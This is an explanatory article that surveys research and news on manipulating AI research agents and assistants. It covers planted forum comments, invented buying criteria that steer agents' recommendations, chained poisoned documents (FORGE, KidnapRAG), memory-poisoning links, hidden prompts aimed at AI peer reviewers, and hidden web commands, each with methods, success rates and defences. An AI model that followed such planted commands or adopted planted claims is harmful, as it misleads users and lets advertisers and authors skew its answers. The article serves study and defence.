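A language model could instead check each snippet for signs of manipulation. The team estimated that checking only user-generated content would add 7% to 11% to the number of calls the agent makes to its model, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. The smaller increase seems acceptable, but the team did not estimate the check's accuracy, so it is unclear how many genuine recommendations it would discard along with the planted ones.

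Finally, the team compared each successfully poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. The pairs scored 0.86 to 0.89 for similarity, where 1 means identical in meaning. Clean reports on differently worded questions from the same cluster scored only 0.72 to 0.80 against one another. A check on overall similarity would therefore flag none of the poisoned reports, which is unsurprising when the attack changes only a sentence or two. Two clean reports on the same wording would have been a fairer baseline. A defender who had a clean report could instead look for names that appear only in the suspect report.

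The team didn't test a check that looks outside the thread for confirmation that SilverPath exists. Such a check might catch invented products, but most advertisers would be promoting real ones, which could pass it.

### What commercial agents cite

The researchers did not attack any commercial product, because they could not intercept its searches and so would have had to post on the live web. Instead, they ran the 176 questions through two commercial products and checked the citations. UGC made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research (3 of 748). Gemini cited at least one UGC page repeatedly in every cluster. It cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity 19 times.

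These figures suggest that Gemini is more exposed to WARP than OpenAI's product, but they don't show how often an attack on either would succeed. An agent can also read a page without citing it, so OpenAI's product may still read Reddit despite its low figure.

An earlier study, *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), put 280 questions about party policies in Japan and the United States to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, five times each. It sorted the cited sites by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. The easiest group included Reddit, X and personal blogs. Its share of citations ranged from 7.2% for GPT-5 on Japanese questions to 30.9% for Gemini on American ones. The study's summary gives about 30%, which matches only the top of this range.

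Mochizuki and colleagues also compared the sentences in each answer with those on the cited pages. Close matches came mostly from official party sites and other sources that are hard to infiltrate, while easily edited pages were more common among the loose matches. A forum page may therefore have little influence on an answer that cites it. The finding may not apply to shopping or restaurants, however, because there is no official source for the best brunch in Detroit, as there is for a party's policy.

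Such figures go out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry analysis from November 2025 that ranked Reddit as the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. In August 2026, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations in the United States fell from 4.01% to 0.44%, according to *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026), an article for OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking AI citations. *ChatGPTのReddit引用が急落 GEO時代もプラットフォーム依存は禁物* (久遠, 2026) reports that another tracking company, Promptwatch, measured a fall of 86.4% in ChatGPT Search and a smaller one in Google's AI products.

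Tousseyn links the drop to a ChatGPT update, but *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* (Southern, 2026) argues that the usual explanation does not establish the cause. The drop also depends on the question. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a search in which ChatGPT singled out one subreddit and took six of its eight citations from there. Someone who plants a comment on Reddit is now less likely to reach the average ChatGPT user, but may still reach people whose questions lead ChatGPT to search a forum.

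### Companies that already post for AI

Around the end of May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and longevity, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, they wrote that companies selling these products were using the forum to get into AI answers. The moderators moved the discussion into weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026).

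Zhang and colleagues write that the moderators recognized the attack and changed their rules after publicity about the study. The dates make this doubtful. The draft appeared on 22 May, according to Search Engine Land, but 404 Media covered it only in mid-June, after it had reported the ban. In their statement, the moderators blame AI search and the surge of interest in peptides. They probably reached their conclusion independently of the study, which makes their account better evidence that such posting is happening.

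One of the moderators gave an example in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone asked for advice about high cholesterol and attached screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After other users replied, the poster edited the question to add a link to the app. The moderator eventually deleted the thread, believing that the app's creators had staged it and used bots for some of the comments. That the thread was staged is one person's judgement, and nobody showed that any AI answer had drawn on it.

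Moderators would have even more trouble with a single comment. Tingwei Zhang, the study's first author, told 404 Media that a planted restaurant tip looks just like a real one, and that a moderator can hardly ban people from recommending restaurants. Triedman said that research agents in effect rely on these volunteer moderators' judgement.

Reddit has a commercial interest in the problem too, because it has content deals with OpenAI and Google, as Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) notes. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's own AI tools remove nearly two million fake votes a day and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. These figures cover all kinds of spam, so they do not show how many of the posts aimed at chatbots get through.

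The best evidence of an effect on live AI answers comes from OtterlyAI, a company that broke Reddit's rules itself. It created four subreddits, posted threads on the same 60 topics in each, and gave some of them fake votes and comments. Tousseyn reports that after 60 days, its subreddits ranked sixth for AI citations in a comparison with 126 established ones. His article gives the total as 474 citations in one place and 3,740 in another. It counts only citations, so it is unclear whether the answers repeated anything from the threads.

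Reddit banned all four subreddits around 22 June for manipulating content. AI tools kept citing them, though less and less often, until 8 August, nearly seven weeks later. Several tools also kept citing the Fudan team's articles after they were deleted. OtterlyAI was easy to catch because it used bots and ran near-identical posts on the same schedule in all four subreddits, while a single comment in someone else's thread would leave far fewer traces.

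## An invented buying criterion that changes a research agent's verdict

In the Cornell experiments on forum comments, an attack counted as a success if the report named the planted product, even in last place. In November 2026, Luo and colleagues at Peking University tried to meet a harder target, making the agent recommend the attacker's product above all others. They compared ordinary promotion with a technique they call agenda seeding, in which planted pages introduce a made-up measure of quality and report that the attacker's product ranks first on it. No page calls the product the best overall or gives the AI any instructions.

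### The power station run

In one run, an agent using the model Kimi-K3 had to recommend one of five fictional portable power stations, which are large batteries for camping trips or power cuts. Wattix Grid was the best and led on three of the four standard buying criteria. Ampere Flow, the attacker's product, ranked third and led on none.

The attacker had three pages on three new websites. The first was a buying guide that agreed with the mainstream reviews and never mentioned Ampere Flow, but it added a passage about an invented measure, the "Transient Load Stability Index" (TLSI). The guide claimed that most reviews overlook TLSI, that it matters more for long-term satisfaction than the spec sheet, and that products differ greatly on it. The other two pages, a technical explainer and a laboratory report, put Ampere Flow far ahead on TLSI.

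The agent began with general queries about power stations, which returned the guide and the explainer. In the second round it searched for TLSI by name and found the laboratory report. It ranked Ampere Flow first in its final report.

### Three ways to use three pages

The full experiment covered 20 product categories, including robot vacuums and electric cargo bikes. For each, the team invented five products and scored them on four criteria, so every question had a known right answer and no model could recognize the brands. A language model then used those scores to write 18 honest pages per category, including reviews, forum threads, buying guides and news articles. A second version kept only six of these pages per category, to imitate a subject that few people write about. A simple keyword search returned four pages for each query.

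The agent searched in three rounds, starting with three queries, taking notes on each source and proposing two or three follow-up queries. It then wrote a short report with citations, a full ranking and a top pick. The team tested Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 in 3,520 runs, including runs with variations and defences.

Each attack used three pages, and the attacker never knew the agent's queries. In ordinary generative engine optimization (GEO), the pages used statistics, expert quotations and an authoritative tone to argue that the target was the best product. A second version added to each page a sentence asking AI assistants to put the target first. The table shows how often the target and the truly best product came first. Each figure comes from 100 runs.

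| Planted pages | Target first, 18 honest pages | Target first, 6 honest pages | Best product first, 18 honest pages | Best product first, 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GEO | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| GEO with an instruction | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Invented criterion | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

The agents read the GEO pages in every run and cited them in nearly all, but hardly ever adopted their conclusion. Adding the instruction made no clear difference. On topics with little coverage, GEO worked in one run with the instruction and six without it. The instruction may have led the models to discount the pages, but these numbers are too small to tell.

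The invented criterion beat GEO by a margin too large to plausibly be due to chance. It lifted the target into the top two in 24% of runs on well-covered topics and 35% on thinly covered ones, while neither of the other attacks exceeded 8%.

Promotional text can still work, as CORE's fake reviews did. In the Peking University sandbox, however, nobody tuned the pages against the model, and the agent also read independent comparisons that ranked the target third.

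### Why other sources outvote praise but not a new criterion

A page that calls Ampere Flow the best power station contradicts every review that prefers Wattix Grid, and the models' answers match the majority. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a similar effect in a simpler setting. They gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and varied the supposed source. Most of the models favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference.

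The attacker has created a data void, because no legitimate page mentions TLSI and so none contradicts what the attacker writes about it. The reviews that favour Wattix Grid cover only the standard criteria.

Data & Society's *Data Voids* says that manipulators who coin a term to mislead human searchers must also spread it, often through the news media. In agenda seeding, the agent finds the term in the guide and searches for it itself.

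An uncontradicted criterion still has to outweigh the others before it changes the winner. Suppose Wattix Grid averages 8.5 out of 10 on the standard criteria and Ampere Flow 7, while the fake laboratory report gives them 5 and 9.5 on TLSI. The overall score is:

overall score = (1 − w) × standard average + w × TLSI score

Here w is the share of the decision that TLSI receives.

| Weight of TLSI (w) | Wattix Grid | Ampere Flow |
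|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.50 | 7.00 |
| 20% | 7.80 | 7.50 |
| 25% | 7.63 | 7.63 |
| 40% | 7.10 | 8.00 |

If the agent gives TLSI the same weight as each of the other four criteria, TLSI counts for 20% and Wattix Grid still wins. Ampere Flow wins only if TLSI counts for more than 25%. This explains why the guide claims that TLSI matters more than the spec sheet. The models do not calculate a weighted sum, but they still have to judge in their reports how much TLSI matters compared with the other criteria.

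Nearly all of the reports mentioned the invented criterion, including every one of DeepSeek's, but the three models differed in how often they ranked the target first. DeepSeek did so in only 2.5% of runs on well-covered topics and 7.5% on thinly covered ones, compared with 22.5% and 47.5% for Qwen and 30% on both for Kimi. DeepSeek usually reported the criterion without basing its ranking on it, and the experiment does not show why.

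*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) documents a related gap between recognizing something and acting on it. Three mid-sized Qwen models could almost always identify which source had the better record, yet swapping the sources' records changed their answers by at most four percentage points. A similar gap protected the user in DeepSeek's case, but in the Qwen models it was a weakness, because they made little use of a good reason to trust one source.

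### How much depends on steering the search

Agenda seeding can change what an agent looks for, as its name suggests. The agents searched for the invented criterion in 72% of runs on well-covered topics and 88% on thinly covered ones. But they often didn't need that search to find the planted results, because their general first-round queries returned a page about the criterion in 40% of runs on well-covered topics and 82% on thinly covered ones.

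Luo and colleagues also tested Qwen and DeepSeek without the buying guide. The attack's success rate fell from 12.5% to 10% on well-covered topics and from 27.5% to 18.8% on thinly covered ones. Limiting the agents to one round of searching lowered the rate on well-covered topics from 12.5% to 6.2%. Given the number of runs, most of these differences could be due to chance. The results suggest that the attack is stronger when it steers later searches, but that it can work whenever the agent comes across the new criterion.

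In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for steering. They attacked GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that runs a first search before dividing the question into subtasks. If that search returns planted documents, the agent may add a subtask based on them, and the searches for that subtask then find more planted documents. One question asked about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents claimed that the mainstream approach had failed and "sonofusion" was taking over, and the agent added sonofusion to its list of things to investigate.

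Each FORGE document argues from an uncontroversial premise towards its claim. Later documents cite the conclusions of earlier ones as if they were independent findings. This is false corroboration in which each document supplies a different step of one argument.

To measure the damage, the team extracted 30 claims from each report and used an AI judge to decide which ones matched the planted documents. They then calculated a weighted infection rate:

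infection rate = total weight of infected claims ÷ total weight of all claims

Factual claims have a weight of 4, recommendations 5, value judgements 6, causal claims 7 and claims that frame the whole subject 8. For example, a report with 20 factual claims and 10 framing claims has a total weight of 160. If three of each are infected, the rate is 36 ÷ 160, or 22.5%. The researchers chose the weights themselves, but other weightings gave the same overall pattern.

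Across 25 questions, five planted documents produced an average infection rate of 26.4%. The attack worked best on questions about future trends (35.1%) and worst on comparisons of methods (14.2%). On a subset of ten questions, FORGE reached 38.5%, compared with 23% for PoisonedRAG.

Pan and colleagues then separated the effect of the subtask list from the effect of the planted evidence. They took subtask lists from runs with one planted document and from runs with five, then reused each list with either one or five planted documents available to the later searches.

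| Subtask list taken from a run with | One document in later searches | Five documents in later searches |
|---|---|---|
| One planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Four extra documents had no effect with the first list, probably because the subtasks seldom led to them. Changing the list alone raised the infection rate by nearly nine points. That rise is probably not noise, although a three-point difference could be, since the full attack scored 26.4% in the main experiment and 29.5% here.

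More rounds of research did not reliably raise or lower the infection rate, but they changed how the planted material appeared in the reports. Short investigations produced reports with an obvious slant, while longer ones presented the material as facts and figures. One report on solar cells described an invented field test in which a new type of panel lost over 40% of its efficiency in eight months. A reader would find this harder to recognize as propaganda than a sweeping statement about the industry.

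FORGE's low infection rate on comparisons is consistent with agenda seeding working on them, because the rate measures how much of a report is contaminated, not whether its verdict is wrong. A product report could contain 28 sound claims and two about TLSI and still recommend the wrong product.

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relies on steering even more. Its chain of documents leads the agent towards an invented subject that only planted pages cover, and the last document contains instructions on what to answer. The attack succeeded 23% to 78% of the time across two agent designs, four models and three question sets, compared with at most 10% for PoisonedRAG. Merging the documents into one cut the success rate on one question set from 39% to 12% for one model and from 51% to 6% for another.

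In most of these tests, the attacker could watch the agent's queries and write documents to match them. Many products reveal some of this information. When Choi and colleagues hid the queries from the attacker in a test of one agent design, the attack succeeded 23% to 38% of the time. A filter that looks for commands could catch KidnapRAG's final document, which contains one, but agenda seeding and FORGE don't use commands.

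### Four defences and their costs

Luo and colleagues tried four defences on Qwen and DeepSeek. Each figure below comes from 160 runs. Tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, are a rough measure of cost here.

| Defence | Target first under attack | Best product first under attack | Best product first without attack | Tokens per clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 10,400 |
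| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 17,600 |
| Root-query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 10,300 |
| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% | 10,500 |

Injection detection, which discards pages containing commands to an AI, found nothing to discard and raised the cost by 69%.

**Root-query anchoring** is a defence that tries to keep follow-up searches close to the user's original question. The Peking University version compares the embedding of each follow-up query with that of the original question and drops queries that are too dissimilar. It removed only 39.2% of the searches for the invented criterion, because a query about the stability of power stations is still similar to a question about power stations. It also removed 9.1% of the ordinary queries. Even when it blocked a search, the agent had often already found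 the planted pages in the first round.

Anchoring did much better against FORGE. Pan and colleagues tested it on the same subset of ten questions, and it cut the infection rate from 38.5% to 18.3% and raised a report-quality score from 0.50 to 0.62. It also roughly halved the infection rate on two other open-source agents, although the results varied widely between questions.

Instead of filtering queries, however, Pan and colleagues repeat the user's question in the prompt whenever the agent plans new subtasks, so the model judges what is relevant. The filter's failure therefore does not show that their version would fail against agenda seeding. There is still reason to doubt that it would work, since reminding an agent that the user wants a power station gives it no reason to ignore a measure of power station quality.

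The **verification prompt** instructs the agent to cross-check its sources, distrust measures that only a few sources report, and base its conclusions on claims that several independent sources support. It cut the attack's success rate from 20% to 8.8%. In a separate test of 20 runs on Kimi, it cut the rate from 30% to zero.

The drawback was that the agent often gave no top pick, in 22.5% of attacked runs and 12.5% of clean ones, even though the evidence in the clean runs pointed to an obvious winner. The effect was worst for DeepSeek, which had little need of protection. Its share of correct picks in clean runs fell to 76.2%.

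Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how common attacks are. At these rates, if one question in ten were under attack, the prompt would prevent about 11 steered recommendations per 1,000 questions and lose about 131 correct ones. Most of the lost answers would become reports with no recommendation, which do less harm than a wrong one. A user choosing a medicine might accept that trade, but someone choosing a vacuum cleaner probably would not.

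**Provenance tagging.** Luo and colleagues designed this defence themselves. Before the agent searches for a named concept, a program checks how many of the websites the agent has read mention it. If only one does, the program labels the pages first found through that search as depending on a single source. The agent must not let criteria supported only by such pages decide its conclusion. The reasoning is sound, because every page returned by a search for TLSI will discuss TLSI, so these pages don't show that anyone else considers it important.

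Tagging prevented eight of the 32 successful attacks and did not reduce the share of correct picks in clean runs. But it triggered in only 21.2% of attacked runs. It apparently would not have triggered in the power station case, because the first round returned both the guide and the explainer, so two websites had already mentioned TLSI. When the attacker put a second guide on another site, tagging lowered the success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference of two runs.

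Counting the websites that support a claim can give false corroboration. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words from one source, either as a single record or split into four. Splitting the text increased its influence on the models' answers by 10 to 33 percentage points.

Luo and colleagues propose grouping records by origin before the model reads them, so that each origin counts only once. But someone has to supply the groups. They prove that no program can always work them out from the text alone, since identical pages could come from one author or several. They suggest looking for other clues, such as links between publishers, each page's history and the date a term first appeared.

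### From the sandbox to the open web

The 16% and 28% success rates are not estimates for commercial products, because the agents read planted pages in at least 99% of the attacked runs, far more often than an attacker could expect on the open web. For example, AI search tools ignored the Fudan team's self-hosted articles, though they cited posts on established platforms.

The search method also favoured the attacker. The sandbox used BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. An invented name appears only on the planted pages, so a search for it almost always returns them. A commercial search engine also uses a site's reputation to rank pages, and it may not have indexed a new site. FORGE has a similar weakness, because its planted documents competed with real web pages but did not have to get past spam filters or domain rankings.

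Commercial agents also read far more pages. This might not protect them much, because another hundred honest reviews would still not mention TLSI, though they would make it more obvious that so few sites do. The team also switched off the models' "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. It is unclear whether extra reasoning would lead a model to discount the criterion or give it more weight.

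Using invented brands removed another obstacle to the manipulation. A model already familiar with the leading power stations might be less likely to rank an unknown one first. That familiarity would instead help an attacker promoting a well-known brand.

Another limitation of the sandbox is that any additional criterion was fake, because the team wrote its pages around four agreed criteria. On the real web, a reviewer may be the first to measure something useful, such as how quickly a battery wears out, and for a while only one site will report it. The tests do not show how often provenance tagging or the verification prompt would lead an agent to disregard such a criterion.

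## Instructions to AI hidden in pages, links and papers

Luo and colleagues added an instruction to their promotional pages, but it made no clear difference to which power station the agents ranked first. Even so, many companies and authors have been hiding commands to AI in links, research papers and web pages.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's chatbot with a request already typed in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were adding a second request, for the chatbot to remember them as trusted sources. Microsoft's security researchers call this "AI recommendation poisoning".

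It relies on a feature of assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which save facts about a user and reuse them in later conversations. One click can affect later answers as follows:

1. The visitor clicks the button. The web address behind it contains the whole request, and the assistant runs it.
2. The assistant summarizes the page, as the visitor wanted, and saves the note about the company.
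3. Weeks later, the user asks the assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant consults its saved notes and treats the one about the company as the user's own preference.

A saved note can influence the answer to any later question on the subject without a search, but only for the person who clicked the link. A comment planted on Reddit has an effect only when a search returns the thread.

Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free code packages and website plugins, marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", make such buttons easy to add.

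These counts of attempts are good evidence that companies are trying this, but there is little evidence that it works. Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked or how much the notes changed later recommendations, and its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot.

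An assistant that saves such a note would still count as a reading agent, because it has changed nothing outside itself. Users can review saved notes in most assistants' settings and delete any they don't recognize.

### Orders hidden in research papers

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and many reviewers get help from a chatbot, often against the rules. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that authors at 14 institutions in eight countries had taken advantage of this by hiding prompts in their papers that asked AI reviewers for praise.

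Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, one more than Nikkei had. All were on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. The instructions were in white text or microscopic type, which a person overlooks but a program extracts with the rest of the text. Ten papers contained only an instruction to write a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to emphasize and trivial weaknesses to mention.

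The true number is probably higher. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) explains that arXiv lets anyone download a paper's source file, where the commands that make text white and tiny are visible. Conferences receive only PDFs. An author could hide a prompt in the conference version and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

Some authors defended the prompts as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules on AI. Lin rejects this defense because a trap would not need to benefit the author. For instance, the prompt could trigger a review of a completely different paper.

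The organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took the same view. ICML's *Publication Ethics* classes a hidden prompt meant to obtain a favourable review as misconduct, even where reviewers are not allowed to use AI. It compares this to bribing a reviewer who is not supposed to accept bribes. ICML found a handful of cases among its accepted papers in 2025 but rejected none, because the conference was about a week away. Another large conference, ICLR, classified hidden instructions as research misconduct for 2026.

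### Conferences set traps of their own

ICML hid instructions in every paper submitted to its 2026 conference. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written by the conference's organizers, describes the method. For each paper, a program picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction telling any AI to include both in its review. The chance of picking a particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases had almost certainly come from an AI.

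The organizers caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted. A person checked every flagged review.

This is the best evidence that hidden instructions affect real reviews, since the reviewers were doing their ordinary work. It doesn't show how often the instructions worked, because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI without being caught. In the organizers' tests, most leading models followed the instructions over 80% of the time. But the instructions were only to include two harmless phrases, and a model might follow these more readily than instructions to hide a paper's faults.

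NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, set similar traps in 2026 and angered some reviewers. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden prompt in it. He withdrew the rejection after finding prompts in a second paper and reading about the traps online. The organizers have told reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalize the papers.

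### Effects on review scores

The earliest tests suggested that the prompts found in 2025 did little. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes adding one of these prompts to two papers and having GPT-4o review each paper five times. The model still listed weaknesses. Its ratings had little room to rise, since it had already given the papers average scores of 8 and 8.3 without the prompt.

Other researchers had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, raised acceptance rates to as much as 100% with very simple prompts, but many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers even without them. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden prompt in 1,441 papers raised the average rating by only 0.35 points, to 7.21. *MMReview* (2025) reports a typical rise of one to two points.

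An average can hide a large effect on weak papers, whose authors have the most to gain. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at papers that scored below 8 out of 10 without an added instruction. In tests of 12 models on a set of 898 papers, a one-line instruction raised a substantial fraction of the low-scoring papers to 8 or above. The effect differed sharply between model families.

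A doctored font hid the instruction. A font links each character code to a shape, and this one linked the instruction's codes to the shapes of other letters. A person saw an ordinary line such as "copyright information", while a program that extracted the text read the instruction.

*Beyond Imitation* (October 2026) reports a test in which text was injected into 50 previously rejected papers. The text strongly influenced every AI review system tested. One system detected the manipulation in eight of the papers and mostly treated it as a serious ethical violation.

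The reviewer's own request matters too. When Lin explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments, the hidden prompts had no effect.

### When every shop manipulates

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) studied what happens when several sellers manipulate an AI answer in which their products appear. These sellers compete directly with each other, whereas an author who hides a prompt in a paper competes only indirectly with other authors.

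Researchers published pages about fake cameras and asked Bing Copilot to recommend one. Given two comparable cameras, Bing recommended both every time. The researchers then added a command in tiny white text to one page, telling the assistant to mention only that page's camera, and Bing recommended it 2.5 times as often as its rival. In a test against real cameras from established brands, the command raised the fake cameras' recommendation rate from 34% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

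The researchers' pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find them, so their questions specified which website Bing should search. To test a more natural question, the team added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked well. The footnote said GitHub was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Bing repeated this claim in all five runs, and Perplexity repeated it in all eight runs in which its default model read the page.

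A command on one page can also promote or suppress a different page. A command on one news page to cite only the fictional *Nachmittag Post* worked in up to 25% of Bing runs. In 80% of the successful runs, the answer did not mention the page that contained the command, so a reader could not have traced the bias to its source.

In another test with four competing products, the researchers varied how many of the product pages contained commands. Each seller did better by adding a command, however many rivals had already done so. But when all four added one, each received fewer recommendations than if none had. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product when several pages contained commands.

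This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Numbers based on the two-camera result illustrate it. Suppose 100 shoppers each ask the assistant for a camera and buy one that it recommends, splitting evenly if it recommends both. If only site A manipulates, the assistant recommends A's camera to everyone and B's to 40 people, so A sells 80 cameras and B sells 20. If both manipulate, suppose the assistant refuses to advise 40 shoppers, who buy nothing, and the other 60 split evenly. The table gives each site's sales.

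| | B stays honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 80 |
| **A manipulates** | A 80, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

Manipulating raises A's sales from 50 to 80 if B is honest, and from 20 to 30 if B also manipulates. The same is true for B, so both manipulate and each sells 30, although each would have sold 50 if both had stayed honest. The 40 shoppers without advice also lose out.

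In the same example, blocking some of the commands may not discourage anyone. Suppose B is honest and the assistant ignores A's command half the time. A can expect to sell 65 cameras (half of 80 plus half of 50), still more than the 50 it would sell by being honest. If the assistant instead drops A's page when it spots the command, which happens half the time, A can expect to sell only 40 and would do better to stay honest. But a rival could then get A's page dropped by planting a command in the comments under it.

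*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) treats the dilemma as a repeated game among sellers, in which each may hold back for fear that the others will retaliate. It similarly concludes that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate.

The search tests are from 2024, and Microsoft said at the time that it was adding protections. Current models may well ignore such crude commands more often, as the models in the Peking University experiment seem to have done.

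### How common hidden commands are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 known phrasings of such commands. Removing tutorials and news articles about prompt injection from the matches left 12,075 commands on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 commands.

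Only 1,521 of these commands, about a tenth, were meant to manipulate a reputation by promoting a product, demanding a citation or forcing a positive review. They came from 139 websites. Far more were meant to disrupt programs that copy web pages, for example by telling them to output random numbers. Others forbade AI systems to reuse the content or were meant to make bots reveal themselves.

Khodayari and colleagues found that nearly 88% of the instructions were hidden from human visitors. About 70% of the total were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or the technical headers that a server sends with a page. Another 2,703 were in the page itself, but the site had made them invisible, for instance by matching the text color to the background or covering the text with something else. Only 236 were visible to a visitor. The rest had disappeared or were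 on pages that would not load.

The team then had 13 models summarize pages containing 100 of the commands. The models followed the commands in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text and in 1.1% when given its HTML code. Small models followed them most often, in 8% of plain-text runs. Converting a page to plain text removes the colours and code that show a passage was hidden, so the command looks like part of the article. In six runs, a model flagged the command but still followed it.

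These rates are far below the 80% that ICML's organizers measured. One likely reason is that ICML's request fitted the task. Two phrases are easy to work into a review, while an order to print random numbers has nothing to do with summarizing a page. Someone who hides a command to get a biased recommendation can also make it fit the user's question, so 3.9% may understate the risk for shopping advice.

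The count is a minimum because the search would have missed unfamiliar wordings, commands in other languages and websites that show a command only to AI agents. It also underrepresents social media. And it could not have found forum comments like those in the Cornell experiments, which praised a product without giving any commands.

### Defences that stop commands but not claims

One of developers' two main defences against planted commands is to train a model to separate instructions from data. They mark outside text, then train the model on examples in which that text contains a command and the right response is to carry on with the user's task. The model can then use information from a page on cameras without following commands planted there.

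The other defence is to detect commands and remove them before the model reads the page. A filter can look for typical phrasings or for text in the same colour as the background. Lin recommends a more general check, which compares the text extracted from a document with the text recognized in an image of the page. Words that appear only in the extracted version are hidden from people. This check should also catch the doctored font, because the image would show "copyright information" where the extracted text contains a command.

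Detection is harder because many harmless pages quote such commands. When Google scanned the web for them, it got an overwhelming number of false alarms from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

Still, both defences benefit because a camera review or research paper rarely needs to contain instructions for an AI, so the user loses almost nothing if such instructions are ignored. The user would lose more if claims about cameras were ignored, since those are what the user asked for. The table shows which defence can help against each kind of planted text.

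| Planted text | Separating instructions from data | Filter for commands | Check for hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to praise a paper, in white text | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Order in visible text on a page | Helps | Helps | No |
| "Remember us" request in a link | No | Helps | No |
| False or slanted claim in visible text | No | No | No |

Separation fails against the link because the request arrives as the user's own message, which the model is supposed to obey.

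Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, show how much an author can gain without hiding a command in the paper. They built a program that rewrites the parts of a paper that frame the work, such as the abstract, introduction and discussion. It may also rephrase the description of the methods, but it may not change the data, figures, equations or results. The program submits each version to an AI reviewer, analyzes the criticism and keeps the changes that help, for up to eight rounds.

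The team tested it on recent unpublished papers, with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini as reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of the papers gained at least one point. Emphasizing a paper's strengths worked reliably, while trying to explain away its weaknesses often backfired.

Yang and colleagues found that ordinary polishing did not explain the gain, though part of such a gain could be legitimate, since a clearer paper deserves some credit. The program also had an advantage because it practised on the model that gave the final score. Less effort produces a smaller gain. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites another study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content added an average of 0.45 points.

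None of these edits breaks current conference rules. Nestaas and colleagues point out that web pages raise the same problem. A shop that expects people to ask for "the best and cheapest smartphone" can use those words to describe its own phones. Search engines have long encouraged websites to match the words people search for, and an AI is more likely to recommend a page that does. To flag the sentence, a filter would have to check whether the phones are the best and cheapest.

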